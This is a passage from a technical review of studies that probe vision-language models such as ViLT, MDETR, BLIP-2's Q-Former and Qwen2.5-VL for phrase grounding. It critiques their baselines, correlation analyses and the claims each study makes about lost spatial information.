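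| Benchmark | Grounding pretraining | Model output | Probe | Joint training | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k | yes | 4.70 | 20.32 | 40.98 | 43% |
| Touchdown | yes | 13.21 | 17.74 | 39.45 | 17% |
| KiloGram | yes | 1.62 | 4.43 | 49.31 | 6% |
| Flickr30k | no | 4.58 | 8.45 | 30.33 | 15% |
| Touchdown | no | 7.00 | 7.02 | 29.94 | 0% |
| KiloGram | no | 1.60 | 1.58 | 16.55 | 0% |

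The versions without grounding pretraining are a cleaner test of whether a task teaches a model to ground phrases, because they had no region labels before the probe. On Touchdown and KiloGram, the probe did no better than the output. The 43% on Flickr30k is much higher, but the grounding pretraining data included Flickr30k Entities, so that result may come from those labels rather than from the game.

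The share of the gap that the probe closes also depends on the measure. With recall at 1 instead of mean IoU, it is 22% on Flickr30k, 12% on Touchdown and 0.3% on KiloGram.

### What reached the probe

The probe took only the decoder's vectors as input, not those from ViLT's own layers, so its result depends on what the decoder does with the phrase. Readers can work this out from the paper's appendix on the architecture.

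ViLT processes the text before the decoder receives a query, so for the llama sentence, the final state of each image patch is the same whether the query is "a head" or "a neck". All information about which phrase to ground enters through *q*, and every location receives the same *q*.

Write *i<sub>x</sub>* for the patch state at location *x*. Leaving aside the mixing of neighbouring patches, the first deconvolution layer computes

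*Ai<sub>x</sub>* + *Bq* + *c*,

where *A*, *B* and *c* are learned. The phrase term *Bq* is identical everywhere, so a probe that read only this sum would share the weakness of an additive probe and highlight the same place for every phrase in the sentence.

The decoder then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and after this step the phrase can change which locations stand out. In the earlier example with *p* for the word and *r* for the animal, two such units are enough to detect a match:

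ReLU(*p* + *r* − 1) + ReLU(−*p* − *r* − 1).

This sum is 1 when both values are "dog" or both are "cat", and 0 otherwise. A linear probe can read the match from the two units if the decoder has learned them during training.

The probe therefore did receive information about the phrase, unlike a probe on a causal model whose image tokens come before the text. But it could use that information only through combinations of phrase and patch that the decoder already computed, and training on the task did little to teach the decoder to compute them. The query during task training was always the entire text in the games, and always "touchdown" or "bear" in Touchdown. Without grounding pretraining, the decoder started from random weights and had never received "a head" or "the dog" as a query until the researchers tested it.

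A low probe score may mean that ViLT's states lack the link between the phrase and the region, or that they contain the information needed to find it but the decoder fails to extract it. A pair probe on ViLT's final phrase and patch states would help separate these cases, although the probe could do some of the matching itself. Training a new decoder on region labels while ViLT stays frozen would also help.

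Kojima and colleagues report no nonlinear probe, no control task and no comparison between layers. Their probe reads all the decoder's layers at once, so its score does not show which layers, if any, contain the information. They also did not probe MDETR, whose complex architecture made it hard to design a reasonable probe. Their conclusion about activations is therefore based on one probe design and one model.

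### How much comes from choosing the right image

In the two games, a predicted region can overlap the correct one only if it extends into the correct image. A probe could therefore raise its score by finding the image that ViLT has chosen, without using the phrase.

The size of this effect can be estimated from the model's own output. On both games, ViLT's recall at 1 after training on the task alone is 0.00, and its mean IoU is almost the same with and without grounding pretraining. One would expect these results if the output map contained no useful information about location and the best threshold kept the whole joined picture. The mean IoU would then equal the share of the joined picture that an average region covers. For Flickr30k that share is 4.70%, so an average region would cover about 6 × 4.70 = 28.2% of its own photograph.

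Regions of that size are plausible for this dataset. In *Phrase Localization Without Paired Training Examples* (2019), a box around the whole photograph was correct for 21.99% of the phrases in Flickr30k Entities.

A probe that ignored the phrase and marked the whole photograph ViLT chose would have a mean IoU of 28.2 when the choice was right and 0 when it was wrong. ViLT with grounding pretraining chooses correctly 63.37% of the time, so this probe's overall mean IoU would be 17.9. The table compares such estimates with the actual probe's results.

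| Game | Grounding pretraining | Marking the whole chosen image (estimate) | Actual probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k | yes | 17.9 | 20.32 |
| Flickr30k | no | 9.2 | 8.45 |
| KiloGram | yes | 4.7 | 4.43 |
| KiloGram | no | 3.3 | 1.58 |

The actual probe beat the estimate only on Flickr30k with grounding pretraining, and by just 2.4 points. The result for recall at 1 is similar. A box around the chosen photograph would be correct for roughly 0.634 × 21.99%, or 14% of phrases, while the probe was correct for 9.85%. These figures are rough because they assume that the output covers the whole joined picture, and because the two studies may treat phrases with several boxes differently. Still, most of the 43% on Flickr30k could come from finding the right photograph.

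Dividing each score by the share of games that the model got right approximates the mean IoU within the right photograph. This gives 32 for the probe, 28 for marking the whole photograph and 62 for joint training. By this measure, the probe closes about 11% of the gap that phrase grounding could account for.

The joined picture also distorts the comparison with joint training, because training on region labels makes ViLT better at choosing the image, raising its accuracy on KiloGram from 29.0% to 62.6%. A probe restricted to the image chosen by the task-trained model would have a mean IoU of only 29, even if it located every region there perfectly. This would close 57% of the gap, so the remaining 43% is unrelated to grounding phrases within an image.

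This setup can badly underrate a model that grounds phrases well, such as MDETR. Kamath and colleagues' pretrained MDETR reaches a recall at 1 of 83.4% on single Flickr30k photographs. On the joined pictures, Kojima and colleagues measured 20.64% for pretrained MDETR before any training on the game. If it picked one of the six photographs at random and then grounded the phrase with its usual accuracy, it would score about 14%.

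The probe's 17% on Touchdown is easier to interpret because the task has no candidate images. With grounding pretraining, the probe's mean IoU of 17.74 is well above the 12.27 that the model's output reached before task training. The average box covers about 3% of the panorama, so marking the whole panorama would score far lower. But the texts tend to mention things close to the bear, so a probe could gain some overlap by marking the area around the predicted spot regardless of the phrase. A baseline that ignores the phrase would have shown how much overlap can be gained this way.

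### What the correlation measures

Kojima and colleagues expected a model that reasons through the text to succeed on the task when it grounds the phrases correctly and to fail when it doesn't, so they took a high correlation between grounding and task success as a sign of such reasoning. But in the games, choosing the right image can produce a high correlation by itself.

Suppose the model looks for every phrase in the image it has chosen. Its IoU is 0 whenever the choice is wrong. When the choice is right, let the example's average IoU have mean *m* and standard deviation σ. If *a* is the share of games the model gets right, the correlation is

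*r* = √[(1 − *a*) / (1 − *a* + (σ/*m*)²)].

With *a* = 0.66 and a standard deviation one third of the mean, *r* is 0.87. The jointly trained ViLT has a correlation of 0.85 on Flickr30k. If every region were the same size, a model that marked the whole chosen image would have σ = 0 and a correlation of 1 without distinguishing between any two phrases.

Some of the reported correlations are hard to reconcile with the intended reading. Without grounding pretraining, MDETR trained only on the task is right in 18.5% of Flickr30k games, barely above chance, and never grounds a phrase correctly by the recall measure, yet its correlation is 0.45. With grounding pretraining, its accuracy rises to 61.4% and its recall to 10.1%, but the correlation falls to 0.39. On KiloGram, ViLT with joint training but no grounding pretraining chooses the wrong figure in more than three quarters of the games, yet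 its correlation is 0.84.

The near-zero correlations of the task-trained ViLT are also poor evidence that success on the task is independent of grounding. If its output covers the whole joined picture for every phrase, the IoU depends only on the sizes of the regions, which have little to do with whether the model wins the game. Probing the same models gives correlations of 0.54 and 0.65 on Flickr30k and 0.48 on KiloGram, but much of this correlation could again come from the choice of image.

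On Touchdown, where this effect cannot arise, joint training raises the correlation only from 0.43 to 0.50 in the version with grounding pretraining. Kojima and colleagues caution that this coefficient is not directly comparable with those for the games, because the task result is a distance rather than success or failure. They suggest that the 0.43 may reflect grounding that the model's output does not show. It may also reflect differences in difficulty, since a cluttered street makes both the bear and the dumpster harder to find.

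Shared difficulty probably matters for tangrams too. In *TRACE* (2026), CLIP had to match descriptions of whole figures to all 1,013 shapes in KiloGram. It did worse on shapes that people find hard to name, with a correlation of −0.26 for the larger of two CLIP models. When a shape hardly resembles a llama, a model may miss both the figure and its neck, even if the model never uses the neck to identify the figure.

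A more informative analysis would include only the games in which the model chose the right image, and test whether the model was more confident when it had grounded the phrases well. An even better analysis would change a single phrase, such as "a long neck" to "a short neck", and check whether the grounded region and the chosen image changed together.

### Learning and architecture

Joint training provides good evidence that architecture is not the obstacle to grounding. After training on region labels, the same ViLT and decoder reach a mean IoU of 40.98 on Flickr30k, 39.45 on Touchdown and 49.31 on KiloGram. MDETR improves similarly, to 42.97, 31.74 and 41.35 on the same datasets. Both architectures can therefore ground phrases far better than they do after training on the task alone.

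Joint training changes the model's states, so it does not show what the states lacked after task training alone. Comparing a frozen Q-Former with an unfrozen one has the same problem. Kojima and colleagues report no positive control, such as running the same probe on the jointly trained model after freezing it.

Kojima and colleagues also varied the number of region labels in joint training, starting from the version with grounding pretraining. On Flickr30k, 5% of the labels produced most of the gain in both grounding and correlation. On KiloGram, 5% was enough for nearly the full correlation, but grounding and task accuracy kept improving with more labels. On Touchdown, grounding improved quickly and the correlation rose more slowly. Five percent of the labels is at most about 22,000 phrases for Flickr30k, 7,300 for Touchdown and 1,700 for KiloGram.

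Such quick learning on Flickr30k is consistent with task training having hidden a skill rather than erased it. The mean IoU of the pretrained ViLT's output on the joined photographs fell from 15.06 before training on the game to 4.70 afterwards. If a few labels can restore the lost ability, ViLT's states may have kept much of what it needs, while the decoder adapted to whole-caption queries. But grounding pretraining had already used labels from Flickr30k, and the other two benchmarks needed more data on at least one measure.

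Task training can also improve grounding. On KiloGram, the mean IoU of MDETR's output rose from 1.95 before training on the game to 11.09 after, without any region labels for tangrams. A model that matched MDETR's accuracy of 46.5% and simply marked the whole figure it chose would score about 7.5, so choosing the right image probably explains much of the rise, but not all of it. On the other two benchmarks, task training made MDETR's grounding worse.

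It is unclear whether better grounding improves task performance. For ViLT with grounding pretraining, adding the benchmark's region labels raised accuracy by 33.6 points on KiloGram, but by 2.5 on Flickr30k and 2.3 on Touchdown. The KiloGram gain has two possible explanations. The model may use the parts to identify the figure, as people do. It may also benefit because the boxes lie only in the correct figure, so each labelled phrase gives it another example of where the right answer is. For captioning and question answering, Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit cite later work in which training objectives for grounding did not make models mention fewer objects absent from the image.

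### Later work with these benchmarks

Kojima and colleagues published the study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024 and proposed testing multimodal language models next. Nobody appears to have repeated the probe on such a model. Later researchers have mostly used KiloGram's figures for other purposes. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) turned the reference game into a conversation in which the listener must select several tangrams over many turns. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) trained Google's Gemma-3-12B to play repeated games, so that speaker and listener could settle on short names for the figures. In *SceneGram* (2025), people described the figures within different scenes, and *Relational Abstractions for Spatial Reasoning with Diffusion Models* (2026) used the figures to test whether image generators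 can assemble the seven pieces into a given outline.

Some newer models do well on a different tangram test. *TangramPuzzle* (2026), which tests spatial reasoning, reports 98.65% accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro on its first task, compared with 77.54% for GPT-5.2 and 29.19% for the open model InternVL3-78B. Matching figures to descriptions remains hard for CLIP. In *TRACE*, the larger version of CLIP ranked the right shape first for only 1.68% of descriptions, compared with 0.1% expected from random choice among 1,013 shapes.

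Researchers still regularly use Flickr30k Entities for ordinary phrase grounding in single photographs. *Where Grounding Accuracy Lives on the IoU Curve* (2026) used 14,481 of its phrases to test a method that improves the edges of predicted boxes.

*Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) also examined the relation between task success and grounding, using different benchmarks. All eight models it covers had higher task accuracy than visual grounding scores, with gaps ranging from 6.3 points for GPT-4o to 14.1 points for an older model. The paper interprets this as a dissociation between the two abilities, but the scores measure different things, and the grounding test could simply be harder. Models with similar accuracy also differed in grounding by up to 10.8 points, which is better evidence that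 one ability can vary without the other.

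## Comparing a frozen and an unfrozen image compressor

Unlike ViLT, a model with a Q-Former compresses the image into 32 vectors before the language model receives it, and this step might discard the locations of objects. Pantazopoulos and colleagues tested this on the Q-Formers of BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP in *Lost in Space* (2024). A linear probe on the frozen Q-Formers located few objects, but the score more than doubled when they trained the Q-Formers together with the probe. They concluded that spatial information was "largely absent" from the frozen output. Their results better support a narrower claim, that the frozen Q-Formers had not linked phrases to locations in a form that a linear layer could read.

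### How a Q-Former could lose locations

In *BLIP-2*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) designed the Q-Former to pass on only the visual information that helps a language model produce the right text. Its 32 queries exchange information with each other in every block and draw on the image in every second block. With the smaller of the two image encoders the team tried, the Q-Former reduces 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers (263,168 in total) to 32 vectors of 768 (24,576 in total).

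That still leaves plenty of room for locations. Each coordinate in a 224-by-224-pixel image needs 8 bits, so a box needs 32, while the output takes up 393,216 bits at two bytes per number. If locations disappear, the cause must be how the queries collect information or what training rewarded.

A query collects information by adding up image vectors, and addition can erase which object was where. Suppose that each vector is the sum of a code for appearance and a code for position, and that one attention head gives equal weight to a brown dog on the left and a black dog on the right. The head computes

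½*V*(brown + left) + ½*V*(black + right).

If the dogs trade places, it computes

½*V*(black + left) + ½*V*(brown + right),

which is the same vector. The module can avoid this by using different heads or queries for the two dogs. *Slot-VLM* (2024) plotted BLIP-2's attention for two images and found that a query does focus on different regions in different heads, but found no clear division of labour among the 32 queries.

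Training did little to make the module represent the dogs separately. Li and colleagues used three losses, all based on images and captions. The first brings the caption's vector close to the most similar query vector, and the second trains the module to write the caption from the queries. For the third, a linear layer uses each query vector to score whether the caption matches the image, and the module averages the scores.

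They also cropped and mirrored the training images at random. Mirroring a photograph makes a caption about "the dog on the left" false, so training may have taught the module to ignore the words "left" and "right".

### Three tasks for one linear layer

Pantazopoulos and colleagues used BLIP-2's Q-Former from the first stage of pretraining, before its developers connected it to a language model. InstructBLIP's Q-Former had been trained further with the language model Vicuna-7B. The queries received both the image and the text. The probe was a single linear layer on all 32 final query vectors, joined end to end.

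For RefCOCOg, the probe used 98,308 weights to predict the four coordinates of the box around the object that a phrase describes. The second task used VSR, a dataset of statements about how two objects in a photograph are arranged, and the probe predicted whether each statement was true.

The researchers designed the third task, Region Cell Matching, to be even easier. They divided each image into a three-by-three grid and combined a RefCOCOg phrase with the name of a cell to make a claim, such as that a certain flower pot is in the middle right. Half of the claims were true. They balanced the false claims so that neither the cell in the claim nor the object's actual cell predicted the answer by itself.

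The table gives test scores in percent. The researchers trained all the models in it on the tasks. ViLT is included for comparison as a model of similar size that keeps its patches.

| Model | RefCOCOg | Spatial statements (VSR) | Grid cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 Q-Former, frozen | 30.26 | 64.97 | 69.49 |
| BLIP-2 Q-Former, unfrozen | 71.72 | 80.50 | 81.35 |
| InstructBLIP Q-Former, frozen | 19.92 | 55.72 | 63.08 |
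| InstructBLIP Q-Former, unfrozen | 69.34 | 76.99 | 80.86 |
| ViLT | 68.93 | 71.53 | 83.25 |
| Random guess | not given | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| People | not given | 95.40 | 92.29 |

The unfrozen modules did about as well as ViLT or better, except on the grid cells. Thirty-two vectors can therefore carry enough information to locate an object when training rewards it. This is the study's best-supported result, and it is similar to what joint training showed about the architectures Kojima and colleagues studied.

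The RefCOCOg scores with the frozen compressor may not reflect any phrase grounding. As the test with "the one" showed, a model can often find the right object in this dataset without a real description. A probe could reach 20% or 30% by drawing a box around whatever is large and central, and the study doesn't rule this out with a baseline that ignores the phrase.

Pantazopoulos and colleagues considered the objection that coordinates are too hard for a linear layer to predict. They answered that the frozen modules also did poorly on the two tasks with yes-or-no answers. But those tasks also require matching text to image, and because a linear layer cannot do this itself, it can succeed only if the module has already done it.

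The yes-or-no tasks are still a fair test for BLIP-2. During pretraining, a linear layer used the same query vectors to predict whether a caption matched an image, so the vectors should suit a linear probe. Like LXMERT, the module had learned to match captions to images in general but did poorly on captions about location.

Some of the frozen modules' success may come from the text alone. RefCOCOg phrases can contain location words, and a claim that "the man on the left" is in the middle right is probably false whatever the image shows. A probe given only the text would have measured this effect.

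### Layers, relations and object size

Earlier layers might have held information that was lost in later ones, so Pantazopoulos and colleagues also trained probes on each intermediate layer. None of these probes improved the results. BLIP-2's scores rose towards the last layer, while InstructBLIP's fluctuated within a small range.

They had expected that early layers might do better because those layers are closer to the image encoder. But the queries start out as the same 32 vectors for every image and gather information about the image block by block, so they should contain less of it in early layers. Testing whether the Q-Former discards locations would require probing the image encoder's vectors before they enter the Q-Former.

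The probe on the frozen BLIP-2 module was right for 74.56% of topological statements, such as whether one thing is inside another, but for 42.05% of directional ones. Unfreezing the module raised the directional score to 75.00%. All four directional scores in the study are multiples of 1/88, so this category probably had 88 test statements. If so, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so 42.05% is not clearly below chance.

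On RefCOCOg, frozen modules did worse on categories whose objects tend to be small or far from the centre. Across categories, the BLIP-2 probe's score had a rank correlation of 0.84 with average box area and −0.51 with distance from the centre. After unfreezing, these correlations weakened to 0.45 and −0.42. Pantazopoulos and colleagues suggested that the Q-Former summarises only the most central things in an image.

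The box-scoring method could produce much of the same pattern. If a predicted box has the right size but lies 30 pixels too far to one side, its IoU is 0.54 for an object 100 pixels wide and 0.25 for one 50 pixels wide. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the prediction counts as correct only for the larger object. A probe that always drew a large central box would also show these correlations.

### What larger probes found

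Pantazopoulos and colleagues then replaced the linear layer with networks of two and four layers. These networks used SwiGLU, which multiplies two projections of its input entry by entry, so they could express a match between phrase and location.

| Layers in the probe | BLIP-2: RefCOCOg | BLIP-2: VSR | BLIP-2: grid cells | InstructBLIP: RefCOCOg | InstructBLIP: VSR | InstructBLIP: grid cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
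| 1 | 30.26 | 64.97 | 69.49 | 19.92 | 55.72 | 63.08 |
| 2 | 32.08 | 65.15 | 69.98 | 25.01 | 58.09 | 68.66 |
| 4 | 34.49 | 65.01 | 70.71 | 34.49 | 59.09 | 69.29 |

The paper reports 34.49% for both modules on RefCOCOg, which may be a copying error. Larger probes hardly helped for BLIP-2, which is the study's best evidence that the frozen module lacks the link between phrases and image regions in any easily readable form. The probes may also have needed more training, since the best settings found for the linear RefCOCOg probe used the longest of the three available training times for both frozen modules.

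The gains were larger for InstructBLIP. Pantazopoulos and colleagues argued that spatial understanding was "built-up" within the probe and was not necessarily a property of the Q-Former. They avoided even larger probes because these might infer features that the model does not use.

Whether this reading is fair depends on the question. If a larger probe predicts locations better than any baseline that ignores the query vectors, those vectors contained the information, but the probe itself may have matched the phrase to the region. If it did so by combining the word "brown" with the stored positions of two dogs, it is fair to say that the Q-Former had not linked the phrase to the dog, but not that compression had discarded the dogs' positions.

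The vectors might also contain the completed match between phrase and region in a nonlinear form. A larger probe would then only decode the match, and dismissing the probe's gain would overlook something the module had computed. Running the same large probe on a text-only model and a separate image encoder would help show whether the module or the probe computed the match.

InstructBLIP's scores suggest that its extra training changed how information was encoded more than how much was kept. It trailed BLIP-2 on the grid cells by 6.4 points with a linear probe but by only 1.3 with a two-layer probe. Pantazopoulos and colleagues proposed that InstructBLIP's module had forgotten fine detail because a capable language model can keep the training loss low without it. The grid-cell scores fit another explanation at least as well. InstructBLIP's final training no longer included the linear matching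 layer, so its vectors were less likely to suit a linear probe. Some forgetting is still possible, because a gap of 5.9 points remained on VSR even with a four-layer probe.

In practice, the compressor's output is used by a language model, which is far larger than any of these probes. When Pantazopoulos and colleagues prompted the complete InstructBLIP, it judged 61% of the VSR statements correctly, slightly more than the best probe on its Q-Former, and 51% of the grid-cell claims, which is close to guessing. It had not been trained on the grid-cell task, so the second result may be low because the question was unfamiliar.

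*InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports VSR scores that depend heavily on the language model. Without any training on VSR, BLIP-2 was right 68.2% of the time with FlanT5-XXL as its language model and 50.0% with Vicuna-7B. The first score is higher than that of any probe on the frozen BLIP-2 module. The comparison is loose, since the Q-Formers were trained differently and a language model can reject some statements as implausible without using the image. Still, a linear probe's score is evidently not the limit of what another model can do with compressed vectors.

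### The unfrozen score as an upper bound

Pantazopoulos and colleagues called the score with an unfrozen Q-Former an upper bound on performance with frozen representations. That score is a useful reference, but it does not bound what a probe could find in the frozen vectors, and the gap between the two scores does not measure lost information.

While the unfrozen module trains, it has access to all 257 vectors from the image encoder. If its original output contained nothing about the left dog's position, it can learn to extract that position from the image. If the output already contained the position in a form that the linear layer could not use, it can learn to rearrange it. Either case could produce the same rise from 30.26% to 71.72%.

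Training also adapts far more weights, because the Q-Former has 188 million parameters, about 1,900 times as many as the linear layer. It can learn what RefCOCOg phrases mean, which objects people tend to describe and how to arrange its output for box prediction. The unfrozen score measures what the Q-Former can learn from the labels while it has access to the image.

The 71.72% score is also not a strict upper limit for probes on the frozen vectors. If those vectors preserved everything about the image and the phrase, an ideal probe could exceed it, as MDETR does with 83.31% on the same test set.

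Measuring the loss would require comparing the vectors before and after compression. The researchers ruled out one way of doing this by not giving a probe separate text and image states, which it would have had to combine itself. They therefore left out models that combine image and text only inside the language model. They also chose not to take states from the middle of such a model, because its extra layers would have made the comparison with BLIP-2 unfair.

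Their reason is sound for testing whether a Q-Former links phrases to regions, but weaker for testing what compression preserves. Dai and colleagues explain that BLIP-2's Q-Former extracts the same features whatever the user asks. Only InstructBLIP's Q-Former also reads the instruction. In the full BLIP-2 model, any link between "the brown dog" and a location must therefore form in the language model, and the Q-Former only needs to pass on where both dogs are.

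Researchers could test this by applying a pair probe twice, first to the phrase with the image encoder's vectors and then to the same phrase with the 32 compressed vectors. The probe would do the matching both times, so a drop in score would be much better evidence that information was lost in compression. They could repeat the comparison with larger probes and more data to check whether the information had only become harder to read.

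### Compression and localisation since 2025

In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained networks to rebuild the image encoder's vectors from the compressed ones. The reconstruction error on COCO was 0.087 for LLaVA, which keeps all 576 vectors, and 0.796 for Idefics2, which uses learned queries to reduce them to 64. It was 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL, which merges neighbouring patches into 144 vectors.

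The last figure is a reason to be cautious about the method. Judging by its size, the error appears to be an average over the vectors' entries. If so, a network that always predicted the average vector would score about 1, because the researchers normalised the vectors. The reconstruction for Qwen2.5-VL was no better than that, yet the model's language component locates objects well from the same compressed vectors. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the compressor lost the information or their network failed to learn the reconstruction.

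In *Grounding-Aware Token Pruning*, Chien, Lin and colleagues (2025) removed image tokens from working models and measured the effect on grounding. They found that much of the damage came from how the remaining tokens were numbered. A language model assigns each token a position number, and because image tokens arrive in a fixed order, this number corresponds to a place in the image. Pruning methods often renumber the remaining tokens from the start, so the new numbers correspond to the wrong places. The table shows accuracy in percent on the RefCOCO validation set with half of the image tokens removed.

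| Model | All tokens | Half, renumbered | Half, original numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 56.14 | 15.34 | 51.42 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 13B | 87.58 | 56.35 | 75.50 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 88.69 | 2.73 | 68.91 |
| Shikra | 87.65 | 9.40 | 49.33 |

Removing tokens lowered scores even with the original numbers, but the size of the drop depended on which tokens remained. Shikra scored 49.33% when the method kept the tokens most important to the image encoder's summary vector, and 80.13% when it kept tokens at regular intervals.

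Chien and colleagues also trained a linear probe to identify each patch's position from its vector in LLaVA's image encoder. Accuracy fell from 98.37% in the first layer to 2.61% in layer 23, whose output goes to the language model, and they concluded that spatial information was nearly lost. But with 576 possible positions, 2.61% is still about 15 times the chance level, and a guess one patch away counted as wrong. Their intervention gives stronger evidence about how the model locates things. When they gave tokens the wrong position numbers without removing any tokens, grounding got much worse while question answering hardly changed, so the model evidently relies on these numbers for location.

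A Q-Former's 32 output vectors also receive position numbers in the language model, but these numbers do not correspond to places in the image, so any information about location has to be in the vectors themselves.

The same problem affects segmentation, in which a model marks the pixels of the object that a phrase describes. In *Position Is All You Need*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) reduced 576 image tokens to 192 in a model based on LLaVA-1.5. Its RefCOCOg score fell from 73.0 to between 8.5 and 12.8 with methods that renumbered the remaining tokens, and to between 60.1 and 62.6 with methods that kept their original positions. When they removed the original positions from the better methods, those methods' scores fell to about 9. A new method that kept evenly spaced tokens, regardless of the image's content, did better than the existing ones.

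Learned queries can support grounding when developers train them for it. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit list several grounding models that use learned queries, including the first Qwen-VL. But they also report that convolutional compressors, which preserve the two-dimensional layout, consistently do better than attention-based ones.

*LLaVA-UHD v4* (Fang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared learned queries with merging neighbouring patches, using the same image encoder, language model and training data. When both methods cut the number of tokens by a factor of four, merging scored 6.9 points higher on average after training on 8 million examples. At a factor of sixteen and with 16 million examples, it scored only 0.4 points higher. Fang and colleagues attribute the advantage to the spatial layout, which merging preserves and queries must learn. The eight benchmarks cover subjects such as mathematics,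 diagrams and reading text in images, but none tests whether a model can locate the object a phrase describes.

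## A 2026 probe with counterfactual controls

Corradini and colleagues' 2026 study, unlike those of ViLT and the Q-Former, probed the hidden states of a language model that receives image tokens directly, as most current models do. Its probe, OTTER, has about 550,000 parameters and reads the states of a frozen Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters. To find out whether those states contain information about which dog a phrase refers to, or only that it refers to a dog, the researchers also tested the probe on pairs of phrases that refer to two objects of the same kind in one photograph. The probe worked on two Qwen models and failed on two models from other families, at least one of which grounds phrases very well when prompted.

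### From hidden states to a map

Because Qwen2.5-VL's image tokens contain nothing about the phrase, a probe has to compare them with the phrase's own tokens. Corradini and colleagues prompted the model to generate a phrase such as "the dog on the left". From one layer, they saved the state *h<sub>i</sub>* of each generated token and the state *v<sub>j</sub>* of each image patch. Two learned linear layers project these states into a shared space, where the probe scales them to length 1. If *z<sub>i</sub>* and *u<sub>j</sub>* are the resulting vectors, the cost of matching token *i* with patch *j* is

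*C<sub>ij</sub>* = 1 − *z<sub>i</sub>* · *u<sub>j</sub>*.

The cost is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The inner product makes OTTER a pair probe, so it can match a phrase to a region even if the model does not match them itself.

The full version adds two penalties based on the model's own attention. One is low for patches that receive much of the token's attention. The other grows with the squared distance between a patch and the centre of that attention. The probe learns a weight for each penalty and can adjust the weights of the two attention-based ones for each token.

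OTTER then turns the costs into a map with optimal transport, which UNITER's developers used in one of their training losses. Imagine that each token has a pile of sand and each patch is a hole of a certain size. A transport plan Π lists how much sand goes from each token to each patch, and it has to use up every pile and fill every hole exactly. The probe computes the plan that minimizes

Σ<sub>ij</sub> Π<sub>ij</sub> *C<sub>ij</sub>* + ε Σ<sub>ij</sub> Π<sub>ij</sub> (log Π<sub>ij</sub> − 1), with ε = 0.05.

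The first sum is the total cost of moving the sand. The second favours plans that spread the sand over several patches and makes the best plan easy to find. The probe starts with a table of the values exp(−*C<sub>ij</sub>*/ε) and alternately rescales its rows and columns until they add up to the sizes of the piles and holes. Corradini and colleagues ran 80 rounds of this rescaling.

Some words, such as "the", refer to nothing in the image, and most patches are not part of what the phrase refers to. The probe therefore adds a "dustbin" to the tokens and another to the patches. It assigns tokens that match no patch to the dustbin on the patch side, and patches that match no token to the dustbin on the token side.

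The map needs the extra pile to depend on the phrase at all. Its value at patch *j* is the sand that arrives from the *T* real tokens,

*O<sub>j</sub>* = Σ<sub>i=1…T</sub> Π<sub>ij</sub>.

Without the extra pile, all the sand in a hole would come from real tokens, so the sum would equal the size of the hole whatever the costs were. Because the probe compares phrase and image only through the costs, the sum would not reflect that comparison.

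Suppose the only token, "left", has half of the sand and the extra pile has the other half. Each of the two dogs has one patch, and each patch needs half of the sand. Moving sand from "left" costs 0.2 to the left dog and 0.4 to the right dog, while moving it from the extra pile costs 0.3 to either. The best plan sends *e*<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4, times as much of the token's sand to the left dog as to the right one, so the left dog gets 88% of it.

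To get the final map, the probe multiplies each *O<sub>j</sub>* by the number of patches and caps the result at 1. Corradini and colleagues trained it on 2,500 RefCOCO images, using the outlines of the referents as labels. The loss was

loss = *L*<sub>Dice</sub> + 0.5 *L*<sub>focal</sub> + 0.02 *L*<sub>TV</sub>.

The Dice loss is low when the map and the outline overlap well. The focal loss measures the probe's error in classifying each patch as inside or outside the outline, and gives less weight to patches the probe already classifies confidently. The last term penalises differences between neighbouring patches, which makes the map smoother.

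Much of this method adds little to the score. The best version reached a mean IoU of 45.8% on the RefCOCO validation set, and a version without the two attention-based costs reached 45.7%. When the researchers replaced optimal transport with a softmax, which spreads each token's weight over the patches independently, the best score was 43.7%. Transport produced more compact maps, but when both methods used the same costs, the softmax was slightly better at separating the correct object from others of its kind, by 0.018 for spatial words and 0.028 for attributes such as colours.

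### Evidence that the probe found the referent

Corradini and colleagues compared their best probe with two controls. One followed the same procedure without a learned projection, comparing the original states directly. The other replaced the learned projection with a fixed random shuffle of the states' entries. The mean IoU was 0.458 for the probe, 0.130 for the direct comparison and 0.135 for the shuffle. If the average referent covers 13% of the photograph, marking the whole photograph every time would score about the same as the two controls.

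The controls show that the probe depends on what it learned from the labels, but not whether the model had already linked the phrase to the region. A learned projection can create that link itself, as it did with the text-only models that Ilharco and colleagues studied. Corradini and colleagues acknowledge this problem and do not treat their result as "evidence for a fully pre-existing grounding geometry".

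They also tested whether the probe finds the specific referent or only an object of the right kind. When the model generated only the noun, 31.0% of the map's weight fell inside the referent's outline, compared with 40.5% for the full phrase. The rest of the phrase therefore helps the probe find the referent, though training the probe on full phrases may explain some of the difference.

The next table breaks the results down by word type. It also includes the probe's results on RefCOCOg, a dataset it was not trained on, whose phrases are more than twice as long. TAM (token activation maps) is an existing method that needs no region labels. Scores are not directly comparable across the two datasets, because the RefCOCO scores are soft IoU, which uses the map's graded values, and the RefCOCOg scores are mean IoU after applying a threshold.

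| Words | RefCOCO: TAM | RefCOCO: probe | RefCOCOg: TAM | RefCOCOg: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole phrase | 0.118 | 0.342 | 0.171 | 0.372 |
| Nouns | 0.106 | 0.310 | 0.134 | 0.332 |
| Spatial words | 0.061 | 0.304 | 0.053 | 0.328 |
| Attributes | 0.119 | 0.285 | 0.152 | 0.328 |
| Relations and actions | 0.077 | 0.172 | 0.077 | 0.208 |
| Function words | 0.060 | 0.244 | not given | not given |

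The probe also works on RefCOCOg, so it did not just learn the terse phrases of RefCOCO. But the photographs in both datasets come from COCO, so this mainly tests the probe on new wording.

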